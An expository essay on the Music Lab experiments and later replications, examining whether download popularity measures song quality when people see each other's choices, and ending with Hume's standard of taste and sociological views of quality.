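# Popularity as a Measure of Quality When People Influence Each Other's Choices

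## The Music Lab experiments and the inference drawn from them

The popularity of an item is the number of times people have chosen it, expressed as a count or as a share of all choices. Newspapers, shops and websites publish these figures because their readers take them as a sign of quality, which is harder to measure. The most familiar example is the bestseller list, which ranks books by copies sold. A customer who cannot read forty new novels before buying one will often treat a high rank as evidence that a book is good. Sales then serve as a proxy for quality, although the word "quality" covers several different things.

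Publishing the list also changes sales, because some customers buy a book because it is on the list, and the next list counts their purchases along with those of people who never looked at one. Social influence is any effect that other people's visible choices have on a person's own choice. Sociologists use the term cumulative advantage when early success causes later success. In their lecture slides *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2008) mention an author who bought and then returned 17,000 copies of his own book. The book sold more than 180,000 copies, and nobody can say how many of those sales his order caused.

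In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) write that people have at least two reasons to follow the crowd when choosing books, films and music. There is too much to choose from (the major record labels alone released about 6,500 new albums in a single year), so people use popularity as a shortcut. They also enjoy having read or heard the same things as their friends.

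Salganik and Watts wanted to explain why hits in these markets sell many times more than the average product, which suggests that they are plainly better, yet the professionals whose job is to recognise hits keep missing them. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, and MCA Records spent $2.2 million on a debut album that sold 378 copies in its first three months. Harry Potter may still have succeeded because it was what readers wanted, and the eight publishers may simply have failed to see it. Testing this would require rerunning history from the day of publication several times. If the book became a hit every time, its own features would explain its success, but if it became one only occasionally, luck would have a large part in it. Nobody can do this with a real book, but it is possible with a small artificial market.

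### The design

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports what 14,341 people did on Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Most participants came from Bolt, a site popular with American teenagers. The first of the two experiments ran from October to December 2004 with 7,149 people, and the second ran from December 2004 to March 2005 with 7,192.

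The experiment needed unknown songs because outside fame would have given some of them an advantage. According to their supplement, Salganik and colleagues drew 201 bands at random from about 1,000 that paid for a premium page on the music site PureVolume, dropped 51 as already too popular, and wrote to the 133 whose addresses they could find. Fifty-one bands sent a song, and the researchers used 48, the most that would fit legibly on a computer screen. A college-radio DJ and Bolt's music editor recognised none of them. The researchers also asked participants whether they had heard of three real bands left out of the final 48 and an invented band, Peter on Fire. About 14 percent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, roughly the same share as for the real bands.

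Visitors to the site gave consent, filled in a short survey, read the instructions and reached a menu of band names and song titles. Clicking a title started the song. While it played, the visitor had to rate it from one star ("I hate it") to five ("I love it"), then decide whether to download it for free before returning to the menu. A download therefore required two steps, trying a song and choosing to keep it, which *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) later modelled separately. The average participant listened to fewer than four songs, and the median participant listened to one and downloaded none.

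The site assigned newcomers at random. About a fifth, some 1,400 people in each experiment, entered the independent condition, where they saw band names and song titles but not what anyone else had done. The rest entered the influence condition, which was divided into eight groups of about 700 people that Salganik and his co-authors call worlds. People in a world also saw how many times its earlier members had downloaded each song. Every world started with all counts at zero and developed separately, and participants did not know that other worlds existed. The eight worlds thus provide the reruns of history that the Harry Potter argument requires.

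The two experiments displayed the songs differently. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid of 16 rows and 3 columns, arranged randomly for each participant, and participants in the influence worlds saw a download count beside each title. In experiment 2, the songs appeared in a single column, which the site sorted by download count in the influence worlds, with the most popular song at the top. Participants in the independent condition saw the same layout as the others in their experiment, but in random order and without download counts. A leading song in experiment 2 therefore had two advantages, a higher count and a better position on the page.

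Participants responded to the counts. Salganik and Watts report how likely a participant was to listen to the song at a given popularity rank, whichever song held that rank at the time. In the influence worlds of experiment 1, the most popular song had about a 20 percent chance of a listen, and a song of average popularity had about a 7 percent chance. In experiment 2, the chances were almost 50 percent for the most popular song and about 5 percent for a song in the middle of the list.

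### Measures and values

Salganik and colleagues measure a song's success by its market share. If dᵢ is the number of downloads of song i, its share is

mᵢ = dᵢ / (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₄₈).

To measure how unequal the shares are, they use the Gini coefficient, which economists know from the study of incomes. It takes the difference in share between every pair of songs and averages these differences, then scales the result so that 0 means equal shares for all and values near 1 mean that almost everything goes to one song. With S songs whose shares add up to one,

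G = (1 / 2S) Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ|.

The average share among 48 songs is about 2.1 percent. A Gini coefficient of 0.5 means that the shares of two songs picked at random differ by about 2.1 percentage points on average, and a coefficient of 0.25 means they differ by half that.

The Gini coefficient describes a single world. Two worlds can have the same coefficient and entirely different hits, so the researchers needed another measure for the differences between worlds, and they called it unpredictability. For song i they take the difference in its share between two worlds j and k, and average over all 28 pairs that eight worlds allow:

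uᵢ = average over pairs (j, k) of |mᵢⱼ − mᵢₖ|.

The overall figure U is the mean of uᵢ over the 48 songs. The independent condition has only one world, so the researchers made it twice as large as each of the others and split its members at random into two halves of about 700 that could be compared. They computed U from the two halves, repeated the split 1,000 times and took the mean. This mean measures how much two groups of this size differ by chance, without any influence.

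The ranges and the independent Gini coefficients in the table come from Salganik and Watts. The means and the values of U come from Krumme and colleagues, who tabulated them from the original data.

| | Experiment 1, independent | Experiment 1, influence | Experiment 2, independent | Experiment 2, influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 (mean 0.35) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 (mean 0.51) |
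| Unpredictability U | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

All sixteen influence worlds were more unequal than the independent world in the same experiment, and every influence world in experiment 2 was more unequal than the most unequal one in experiment 1. Salganik and Watts note that the typical influence world was about as unequal as incomes in France in experiment 1 and about as unequal as incomes in Nigeria in experiment 2.

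In the influence worlds of experiment 2, U, the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, was 0.0127, or about 60 percent of the average share of 0.021. In experiment 1 it was a little under 40 percent of the average share. Chance accounts for a fair part of these differences, since even two random halves of the independent condition differed by roughly a fifth to a quarter of the average share. The gap between the influence and independent conditions was still statistically significant in both experiments (p < 0.01 for both measures).

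The comparison between experiments 1 and 2 is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions but could not randomly assign them to experiments. They recruited for the two experiments through different parts of Bolt, and 36 percent of participants were women in the first and 74 percent in the second, though they saw no reason to think that this mattered much. The Gini coefficient in the independent condition also fell from 0.24 to 0.19, which Salganik and Watts attributed to the change from a grid to a list. U was about 50 percent higher in the second experiment's influence worlds than in the first's, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p of about 0.06).

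### How good songs and bad songs fared

Each song's share of all downloads in the independent condition, or independent share, measures its popularity among participants who could not see download counts. In the 2006 paper, Salganik and his co-authors called this share the song's quality, sometimes in quotation marks. By 2008 Salganik and Watts were calling it "appeal", and in 2009 they wrote that appeal is not necessarily the same as quality.

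Songs with a large independent share did better on average in the influence worlds, but results varied widely. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. The best songs were the least predictable in market share, because a good song that caught on could get a far larger share than the others while an equally good one stayed near the average. Songs in the middle varied most in rank.

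Duncan Watts gave an example in "Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?", an essay for *The New York Times Magazine* of April 2007. The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th of 48 in the independent condition, but it finished first in one influence world and 40th in another. Watts added that a song from the top five of the independent ranking had only a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top five of an influence world. A song chosen at random would have had a chance of about 10 percent, so the independent ranking partly predicted success.

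In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language models in place of listeners and also reanalyzed the human data. Across all pairings of a song with an influence world, the correlation between a song's share in that world and its independent share was 0.74 in experiment 1 and 0.56 in experiment 2. The choices of the first 30 people in a world were a poor guide to what everyone after them downloaded in experiment 1 (a correlation of 0.32), but in experiment 2 they were a better guide than the independent shares, with a correlation of 0.72. Thirty people at the average rate of experiment 2 made about forty downloads, fewer than one per song, yet later participants, who saw a sorted list, largely reproduced the ranking based on those downloads.

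A test by Salganik and Watts makes the independent shares look less useful for prediction. They imagined an executive who wants to forecast the shares of all 48 songs in an influence world of experiment 2. If the executive guesses that every song gets an equal share, the errors add up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. Knowing the independent shares reduces this to 0.65, an improvement of 16 percent. But some of the remaining error arises because shares differed much more from song to song in the influence worlds than the independent shares did. A forecast that used the independent shares unchanged would therefore have had a large error even if it had put all 48 songs in the right order.

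Salganik and Watts guess that the average over thousands of influence worlds would closely follow the independent shares. A real market is a single world, so its participants cannot compare it with others. A hit also seems obvious to them in hindsight, because the more people copy each other, the more they appear to agree about what is good. Salganik and his co-authors expected influence to be stronger outside the laboratory, where advertising and critics add to it and people discuss what they like. Music Lab kept each participant in a single world and gave them no way to exchange opinions.

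### Repetitions

The 2006 paper covers the first two of four experiments. Salganik (2008), in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, documents all four, which had 27,267 participants in total. In the last experiment, some participants saw inverted download counts.

The third is the experiment that Salganik and Watts published in 2009. To test whether the result held for people other than American teenagers, they wrote to 13,546 people who had taken part in an unrelated online study. This brought in 2,930 participants, who were older, more often male and more international than those in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts divided them between one independent world and two influence worlds with the sorted list. The new participants listened to about twice as many songs as those in experiment 2 but downloaded only 17 percent of what they heard, compared with 40 percent. Their tastes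 also differed, with a correlation of only 0.37 between the two groups' independent shares. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight influence worlds in experiment 2, but now came fifth in one influence world and sixth in the other.

The overall pattern held with the new audience. The independent world had a Gini coefficient of 0.27, and the two influence worlds were about as unequal as those of experiment 2. Unpredictability was again higher when counts were visible, although it seemed lower than in experiment 2. Salganik and Watts suspect this is because participants sampled seven songs each, compared with between three and four in the earlier group, and so were less likely to miss a good one. The evidence for a difference from experiment 2 is limited, because two influence worlds provide only one pair to compare.

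Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021), in *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, applied the Music Lab design to pictures. Their website showed images of hybrid animals generated by a neural network, so it was very unlikely that anyone had seen them before. Visitors could vote for an animal by "feeding" it. In half of the sixteen worlds, each picture grew with its votes and the page showed the vote count; in the other half, all pictures were the same size. The analysis covers 2,370 votes by 549 people. Visible votes raised the Gini coefficient by 0.077, from about 0.62, and also raised the measure of unpredictability.

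The first of these findings is firmer. Epstein and colleagues had announced the test of inequality in advance, but they changed how they computed unpredictability after the fact. They also stopped at about half the planned 1,000 participants because too few people came. Their independent condition was less independent than Music Lab's. Half of the sixty pictures on offer were always the ones with the most votes so far, and the list version of the page ordered pictures by votes even where it hid the numbers. Earlier visitors could therefore influence later ones in both conditions, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

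However, social influence had no detectable effect in one laboratory study by Antenore and colleagues, which Epstein and colleagues discuss. The study used only ten songs, few enough for every participant to try them all, so nobody needed other people's choices as a shortcut.

### The inference

These experiments matter beyond the 48 songs because they seem to show how well popularity indicates quality. Salganik and his co-authors wrote in 2006 that popularity in the independent condition "provides a natural measure of the song's quality", which reflects both the song's features and the tastes participants brought with them. They also concluded that, where people influence each other, "markets do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences". The argument connecting these two statements has five steps.

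1. People in the independent condition choose without influence from one another, because they see neither download counts nor an order that depends on them.
2. Their choices therefore show their own preferences.
3. The sum of these choices ranks the songs by how much this group of people prefers them.
4. That ranking is a ranking by quality.
5. Visible counts break the link between popularity and that ranking, so that the same songs, with equivalent audiences, finish in a different order from one world to the next.

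## What download counts measure when people choose alone

Steps 1 to 3 of this argument concern only the people who saw no download counts. The precautions that Salganik and his co-authors took make it fairly safe to claim that these people chose independently. The claim that their choices rank the songs by how much the group preferred them is weaker, because a download depends on two decisions, and participants make the first before hearing any music.

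### The precautions

Random assignment matters most because it means that people in the independent condition had, on average, the same tastes and patience as people in the influence worlds. So if a song fared differently in the two conditions, a difference in audience is unlikely to be the reason.

Position on the page could also have distorted the choices. Krumme and colleagues found that participants who saw no counts were more likely to click on songs at the top of the column and on the last one. In the grid, they preferred songs on the left. A fixed order would have given some songs a lasting advantage, but each participant saw a new random order, which spread the good positions about evenly across the songs.

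A third danger was that participants might already know some of the bands. The researchers excluded any band that had played in more than ten states, given more than 15 concerts in the past 30 days, appeared on the Warped Tour (a travelling rock festival) or drawn 30,000 or more hits on its PureVolume page. Salganik and colleagues admit that these limits are "ultimately arbitrary", and Epstein and colleagues, who used computer-generated animals partly to avoid the problem, call them ad hoc. Familiarity is a minor worry, though, because an invented band seemed as familiar as the real ones in the survey. Participants were evidently reading the survey's questions, since Salganik reports that 71 percent said they knew U2 "pretty well".

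The researchers could not stop friends from talking, so they asked participants how they had heard of the experiment. They discarded the data of anyone who had heard about a specific song or band from a friend, or about the experiment from one of the bands. They also discarded anything participants did after logging off or more than two hours after registering, since by then they might have discussed the songs with each other. If a participant downloaded a song more than once, it counted as one download. Two bands posted links to the experiment on their websites and removed them when the researchers asked.

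Some contamination probably remained. Salganik and colleagues argue that it would have made the measured effect of influence smaller, because people in the independent condition who copied their friends would have made that condition more unequal, and so more like the influence worlds.

The ratings also suggest that people downloaded what they liked. In experiment 1, the correlation between a song's average rating and its conversion rate, the fraction of listeners who then downloaded it, was 0.87. Salganik and Watts give 0.91 for each of the next two experiments. Participants were also more likely to download a song the more stars they gave it. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because the same person made both judgments in succession, and someone who has just given a song five stars may feel they should download it. But the correlation would have been far lower if people had downloaded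 songs at random or taken everything because it was free.

The correlation, however, supports the conversion rate as a measure of quality, which is different from the independent share. A song that nearly every listener keeps will still have a small share if few people listen to it.

### Trying a song and keeping it

Suppose N people visit the site. If tᵢ is the trial rate of song i, the fraction of visitors who click on it, and cᵢ is its conversion rate, then its download count is

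dᵢ = N × tᵢ × cᵢ.

Dividing by the total for all songs removes N and gives the song's share:

mᵢ = tᵢcᵢ / (t₁c₁ + t₂c₂ + … + t₄₈c₄₈).

When participants in the independent condition decided what to click on, they could see only names, such as "Baseball Warlock v1" by Cape Renewal or "The Bolshevik Boogie" by Sum Rana. The trial rate therefore depends on how attractive the names are and what they suggest about the music, and only the conversion rate depends on the sound.

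Krumme and colleagues found almost no relation between trial rate and conversion rate in the independent condition of experiment 2. Across the 48 songs, R squared was 0.012, so differences in trial rate accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in conversion rate. Attractive titles therefore did not tend to belong to songs that people liked once they heard them, and the two rates would rank the songs differently.

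There are only 48 songs, and each conversion rate comes from about 118 listens, so a true correlation of nearly 0.4 could have produced a figure this low by chance. Even if the correlation were that high, trial rates would account for only about 15 percent of the variation in conversion, so a title would be a poor guide to whether people keep the song.

To see how this affects a ranking, suppose a thousand people visit a site that offers songs A and B, among others.

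| | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors who try it | 200 | 80 |
| Trial rate | 20% | 8% |
| Visitors who download it | 40 | 32 |
| Conversion rate | 20% | 40% |

Song A ranks higher by downloads, but people who heard song B were twice as likely to keep it. If 200 people had tried B, as they did A, and the extra 120 had kept it at the same rate as the first 80, B would have had 80 downloads to A's 40. Nobody in this example influenced anybody else, but A still leads because its title attracted more listeners.

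Something similar happened to a real song on Music Lab. Salganik's documentation of the data gives the figures for "This Upcoming Winter" by the band Ember Sky, which got 164 listens and 44 downloads in the independent condition of experiment 1. The average song got 112 listens and 33 downloads. Ember Sky's downloads were thus a third above average, although only 27 percent of the song's listeners downloaded it, slightly fewer than the 29 percent for all songs together. Its good result came from the number of people who clicked on it. (The experiment ran from October to December, which may have helped a song with that title.)

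Later models usually have separate trial and conversion rates. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) describes simulations of a market with 50 songs. In one setting the two rates are independent, roughly as Krumme and colleagues found. In the other, which the paper calls an extreme case, they are negatively correlated, so the songs people would most like to keep tend to be those they are least inclined to try. Because download counts depend on the product of the two rates, the songs' counts are closer together in this second setting and are a poor guide to either rate.

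The design of the page also affects download shares. Salganik and Watts think the independent shares were more equal in experiment 2 than in experiment 1 because people spread their listens more evenly over a list than over a grid. Experiment 3 also used the list, but its shares were less equal, and they suspect this was because the songs differed more in how often a listen led to a download. The gap between the favourites and the rest can therefore change because of either listens or downloads per listen, and it is impossible to tell which from the shares alone.

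### Whether the title belongs in the measure

Salganik and Watts had the data to rank the songs by conversion rate alone, without the trial rate. They call the conversion rate a song's "batting average", a term from Aizen and colleagues' earlier work on web traffic, and use it to compare two audiences. But they measured preferences by share of downloads, because people in the independent condition are by definition unaffected by what others do, which they argue makes their behaviour a "natural measure of preexisting population preferences".

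That reason applies to titles as well as music. Somebody who clicks on "Robert Downey Jr." by Evan Gold because the title is funny is acting on their own taste. The share is also a practical baseline because the songs had the same titles in every influence world, and attractive titles drew clicks there too. A baseline that excluded the effect of titles would make some of that effect look like social influence.

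Conversion rates also have a weakness, because they measure the response of only those people whom the title attracted. Suppose that song B's title suggests heavy metal, and that the 80 people who tried it were mostly metal fans. If the other 920 visitors had heard it, perhaps only 5 percent of them would have downloaded it. That would add 46 downloads to the original 32, making 78 among 1,000 people, or about 8 percent. If song A's title attracted a typical cross-section of visitors, 20 percent of all visitors would download A after hearing it. More people would then want A than B, even though B has the higher conversion rate.

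Krumme and colleagues found that the probability of a listener downloading a song they tried did not depend on how many songs they tried, which makes strong self-selection by title less likely. People who listen to most of the menu cannot be choosing very carefully by title, so if careful choice made downloads more likely, people who tried only one or two songs should have downloaded a larger fraction of them. Heavy listeners could still be keener on new music in general, which would hide the difference. The finding is also an average over all songs, and a few songs with very specific names could be exceptions.

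A conversion rate also reflects a quick judgment. Participants could rate a song at any point while it was playing, which may have put songs with slow openings at a disadvantage.

Salganik and Watts refer to "preexisting population preferences", but earlier in the same paper they side with psychologists who hold that people do not have stable preferences. On that view, people construct a preference while deciding, and details of the situation affect the result. If so, the independent condition removes only one of those details, other people's choices. Other details, such as the layout of the page and the wording of the titles, still affect what people choose.

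The experiments do suggest that the order of the songs was fairly robust to such details. The songs' average ranks in the influence worlds of experiments 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.93, even though the layout changed from a random grid to a sorted list. But each rank is an average over eight worlds, which smooths out most of the chance variation. The ranks also come from people who saw download counts, so they are only indirect evidence about people who did not. And because the titles stayed the same, a stable attraction to certain titles would help produce a high correlation, as would a stable taste in music.

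### How few people decide a ranking

In the independent condition of experiment 2, 1,446 participants made 2,192 downloads, or about 46 per song. Each participant could count only once per song, so the average song's position depended on about 46 people.

If the experiment were repeated with new people from the same population, this number would vary. The standard error of such a count is about its square root, here a little under 7, so a song with 46 downloads could easily have had 35 or 55. For two average songs, the standard error of the difference is nearly 10, so a gap of less than about 20 downloads is weak evidence that the population prefers one to the other.

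In the independent condition of experiment 2, a song's share of downloads differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points between random halves of the participants. The Gini coefficient for groups of the same size was 0.19, which implies that the shares of two different songs differed by about 0.8 points on average. So in groups of 700 people, the chance difference in one song's share between two groups was about half as large as the difference between two songs.

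The full group of 1,446 gives a more reliable order than either half. The songs at the top were almost certainly more popular with this population than those at the bottom, but the order in the middle is much less certain. If the counts roughly follow a bell curve, a change of one standard error in the count for a song in the middle is enough to move it eight or ten places, so the independent rank of "Lockdown", 26th, is quite uncertain.

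Download counts become more precise as the group grows, but slowly. In the fourth experiment, 3,997 people in the independent condition made 5,089 downloads, or about 106 per song, which reduces the standard error from roughly 15 percent of an average song's count to roughly 10 percent.

The downloads also came from a minority. The median participant in the independent condition of experiment 2 downloaded nothing, so at least half the participants had no part in the ranking. The 2,192 downloads came from at most about 720 people, who averaged at least three each. The median number of listens was one, so the less active half of the participants accounted for at most 13 percent of the listens.

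In an extreme case, the seventh participant in one of experiment 1's influence worlds downloaded almost every song. Salganik and Watts mention this because that world's Gini coefficient dropped sharply and took a long time to recover. In the independent condition, such a person barely affects the order of the songs, since adding one download to every song changes no ranks. But someone who downloads 15 of the 48 songs does affect the order, and has fifteen times the effect of someone who downloads one.

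This would matter a great deal if active users had different tastes from everyone else, but Krumme and colleagues found no sign that they did. On average, people who tried many songs and people who tried few were equally likely to include any particular song among those they tried. That is reassuring about light users who tried at least one song. The preferences of people who downloaded nothing remain mostly unknown, although their ratings would give some indication.

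Download counts also hide how strongly people feel. Participants either downloaded a song or didn't, and downloading one didn't stop them from downloading others. A song that 50 people find pleasant enough to keep will rank above a song that 40 people love. The ranking shows how many people wanted each song, which is only part of how much the group preferred it.

### The menu and the audience

The shares of all 48 songs must add up to one, so a share measures a song's popularity only relative to the other songs on offer. Shares cannot show a fall in the popularity of the songs as a whole. For example, 46 of the 48 songs had a lower conversion rate with the older audience of experiment 3 than with the audience of experiment 2, but the average share was necessarily 1 in 48 in both experiments.

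Changing the menu can also change the order. Most people tried only a few songs, so a click on one title often took the place of a click on another. If a site adds a second acoustic ballad to a menu that has only one, the two will probably divide the clicks of people who want a ballad. Both may then fall below a rock song that the first ballad used to beat, even if nobody's taste has changed. The mix of 48 songs on Music Lab was accidental, since it depended on which bands answered an email and which song each band picked.

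What a count measures depends on the length of the menu. If everybody tries everything, as people could with the ten songs of Antenore and colleagues, every trial rate is 1 and the count depends on conversion alone. On a menu of thousands, few people will try any given item, and small differences in how noticeable the titles are could matter more than large differences in how much people like the items. The count's meaning also depends on the medium. Epstein and colleagues point out that someone looking at a picture forms an impression at once, so there is no separate stage of trying it. A vote for one of their animals therefore doesn't obviously divide into two steps like clicking on a song and keeping it.

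A different audience produces a different ranking. The correlation between the independent shares of experiments 2 and 3 was 0.37. Sampling error would keep it below 1 even if the two audiences had identical tastes, but roughly correcting for that raises it only to about 0.45. The two songs whose conversion rate rose in experiment 3, "Life's Mystery" and Silverfox's "Gnaw", were among the more mellow on the menu, according to Salganik and Watts.

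The participants in experiment 2 had responded to an offer of free music from bands they did not know, and half of them were under 18. The most popular song in the independent condition was therefore the most popular with visitors of this kind in the winter of 2004–2005. In the supplement to their 2006 paper, Salganik and colleagues predicted that different participants would make different songs successful, but that the overall amounts of inequality and unpredictability would stay similar.

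### From "quality" to "appeal"

The 2006 paper already hints at this dependence by counting participants' existing preferences as part of what it calls quality. Its abstract uses the word without quotation marks in the statement that success was "only partly determined by quality". In The New York Times in April 2007, Watts put the word in quotation marks but added "intrinsic" before it, which is hard to reconcile with a measure that partly depends on who visits the site.

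By 2008 Salganik and Watts had changed the measure's name to "appeal", though they kept the same formula. In the 2009 paper they explain that they changed the name because quality in cultural products is "notoriously difficult—some might say impossible—to measure objectively", and they cite several sociologists of art and culture in support.

Their stated reason is a general doubt that anyone can measure quality objectively. That doubt is unrelated to the two decisions behind a download, since someone who thought quality could be measured objectively would still have to decide whether an attractive title is part of it. "Appeal" happens to suit a measure that includes the title, because both names and music can appeal to people.

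In 2012, Krumme and colleagues gave both words new meanings, calling the trial rate "appeal" and the conversion rate "quality". The 2014 simulations use the same definitions. A reader who goes from one paper to the next can easily misunderstand the results.

| | Share of independent downloads | Trial rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues (2006) | "quality" | no special name | no special name |
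| Salganik and Watts (2009) | "appeal" | no special name | "batting average" |
| Krumme and colleagues (2012) | no special name | "appeal" | "quality" |
| *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) | no special name | "appeal" | "quality" |

The word "quality" came back a few years after Salganik and Watts had given it up, now referring to something closer to the music. Their 2009 objection applies just as much to this new meaning, because a conversion rate still depends on who is listening, as the 46 songs that did worse with an older audience show.

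### The independent share as a baseline

The independent share is much more reliable as a baseline for measuring social influence than as a measure of quality. It does not matter for a baseline whether people downloaded a song for its title or its chorus, or whether they had good taste, because the songs, their titles and the population were the same in the influence worlds. If the results there differ from the independent shares by more than chance allows, then showing people the counts, along with the sorted order in experiment 2, caused the difference.

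The independent shares also help predict what other people choose. When Salganik and Watts extended their forecasting test to experiment 3, the independent shares of the same audience reduced the error by 38 percent, compared with 16 percent in experiment 2. The outcome of an influence world with the other audience was of little use for prediction, reducing the error by 2 percent in experiment 2 and increasing it by 3 percent in experiment 3. Even the other audience's independent shares predicted better than that. Salganik and Watts warn against making too much of these comparisons, which they did not design the experiment to test, but the results are what one would expect if the choices people make alone reflect something about a song that partly applies to other people too.

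An independent share therefore estimates, with a sizeable margin of error, how a particular population would divide its downloads among a particular set of songs if its members saw only the names and didn't know each other's choices. This is enough to establish that "Lockdown" did far better in one influence world than among people who chose alone. To claim that it beat better songs, we must also assume that the songs this population would have downloaded more often when choosing alone were the better ones.

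## Whether what people prefer is what is good

Step 4 of the argument equates a ranking by preference with a ranking by quality. Whether that is right depends on what "quality" means. People who argue about bestsellers and hit songs use the word in at least four ways. A good song may be one that a given population likes on average, one that people like once they know it well, one that informed judges approve of, or one that has merit whether or not anybody likes it.

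### Four meanings of quality

Average liking is the easiest to measure. Researchers could play all 48 songs to a random sample of the population, in a new order each time, and average the ratings. A song's independent share approximates this average, apart from errors caused by titles and small numbers, and it holds only for the population that supplied it. If quality means average liking, step 4 is nearly true by definition, but it is a weak claim. Saying that "Lockdown" beat better songs in the world where it came first would mean only that it beat songs Bolt's visitors liked more when they chose alone.

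People change their minds about songs, and many would call a song good only if they still liked it after hearing it ten times and thinking about it. Measuring this takes longer. Researchers would have to ask for a new rating some weeks later, or record how often people still played what they had downloaded. Music Lab recorded only first impressions, so the independent share could indicate considered liking only if the songs that people like at once are mostly the ones they go on liking. (Platforms that record clicks face a similar gap between what users do and what they would want on reflection.)

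People disagree about how much a first impression is worth. In *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, Nanay contrasts the philosopher Richard Wollheim, who looked at a painting for two hours on average before judging it, with the critic Clement Greenberg, who was known for deciding in a split second. Nanay regards both as extremes and thinks it would be surprising if first impressions and considered judgments were completely unrelated.

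Researchers could find out what informed judges think by asking experienced musicians and critics to listen to the songs separately, without titles or download counts, and then comparing their verdicts. A song's share of downloads when people choose independently doesn't measure informed opinion, because a novice's download counts as much as an expert's. But chance can affect experts' judgments too. In *Stardom and Talent* (2005), the economist Moshe Adler describes a study of the Queen Elizabeth Piano Competition by Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours. The pianists play in random order, yet the order affects the results, and those who do well in the competition have more success afterwards.

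Merit is hardest to measure if it does not depend on whether people like the work. A song could then be good even if nobody ever enjoyed it, perhaps because it is original or well constructed, and the evidence would have to come from the music itself. Adler reports that William Hamlen tried to find such evidence by measuring the harmonic quality of singers' voices and comparing it with their record sales. Singers with higher harmonic quality sold more records, although harmonic quality varied far more than sales did. Günther Schulze objected that harmonic quality may not be what makes a rock or folk singer good.

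A similar objection would apply to almost any such measure, since somebody has to decide which property counts. An independent share could be indirect evidence of merit if people tend to notice merit when they hear it. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (Meskin, Phelan and colleagues, 2013) says that most philosophers of art presume people do, at least to some extent. To confirm this, we would need another measure of merit to compare the share with.

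### Goods that can be checked

The quality of some goods can be measured without relying on what people prefer. If a thousand people each choose an answer to a sum, a calculator shows whether the most popular answer was correct. Testing a medicine takes more work, but researchers can assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo and compare how many recover in each group. The patients' own preferences would be a poor guide, because people who would have got better anyway may credit whatever they took. In cases like these, researchers can find out how closely independent choices match quality and where they go wrong.

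Judgments of a song's quality can't be checked against a list of correct answers. In his 1757 essay *Of the Standard of Taste*, the philosopher David Hume describes a common view of how feelings about an object differ from opinions about facts. On this view, only one of a thousand different opinions about a matter of fact is true, but a thousand different feelings about the same object can all be right, because a feeling doesn't refer to anything beyond itself.

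Many goods have some qualities that anyone can check and others that are a matter of taste. A travel guide, for example, can give the wrong opening hours and also have a tedious style. Sport is also mixed. Adler notes that athletes in a competition all perform the same task, which makes their talents easier to compare than those of artists. Even so, a study of Italian football found that players' incomes were more unequal than their talent, and attributed this to spectators' preference for stars over equally talented but lesser-known players.

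### Hume's standard of taste

Hume thought some tastes were better than others. He wrote that ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as thinking a molehill as high as Teneriffe. But he also held that beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a property of objects, so he had to explain how one person's feeling could be better than another's.

Hume assumes that human minds are built alike, so that certain qualities in a work are naturally suited to please. Many people miss these qualities because they lack practice, are prejudiced or are in a hurry. He therefore takes the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of people without these defects. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, lists the five marks of Hume's "true judges": delicacy of taste, practice, comparison with other works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense.

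To explain delicacy, Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask, and both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other of iron. Bystanders laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that the two men could taste what others missed, but not that the wine was good.

By Hume's criteria, Music Lab's participants were badly placed to judge. He thought a work of any importance needs more than one reading, because the first brings a "flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses the feeling of beauty. Most participants heard each song once, on a website, and nobody tested whether they had any practice in judging that kind of music. If Hume is right, the independent shares reflect many hasty feelings, which may still be right on average but are not the standard of taste.

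Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle, because good works are those that good judges approve, and good judges seem to be the people who approve good works. Windsor replies that Hume has a separate way to identify good works, the test of time. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and readers in Paris and London still admired him two thousand years later, in Hume's day. Works like these show which qualities please people generally, and we can then test a would-be judge by whether he or she notices those qualities.

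This reply avoids the circle, but it works only if audiences judge fairly independently. Music Lab kept its worlds separate, whereas Londoners learned to admire Homer from teachers and critics who had inherited the admiration. Hume believed that authority could make a bad poet popular only for a while, because foreigners and later generations would see the faults. That may be true, but a long-lasting reputation is weak evidence for it if the reputation has been influencing readers all along.

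Good judges might also disagree. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) offers a reading of Hume in which the judges' joint verdict includes "blameless differences" and does not depend on their agreeing. In that case, Hume's standard might rule out some rankings of the 48 songs without showing that only one is correct.

### Quality as a social construction

Many sociologists doubt that such a standard exists. In their 2008 paper, Salganik and Watts cite Howard Becker and Pierre Bourdieu for the view that quality is largely a social construction. Becker described how artists, dealers, critics and audiences together make reputations as well as works. Bourdieu used surveys in France to argue that taste in music and painting follows education and class, and that people use taste to mark their social position.

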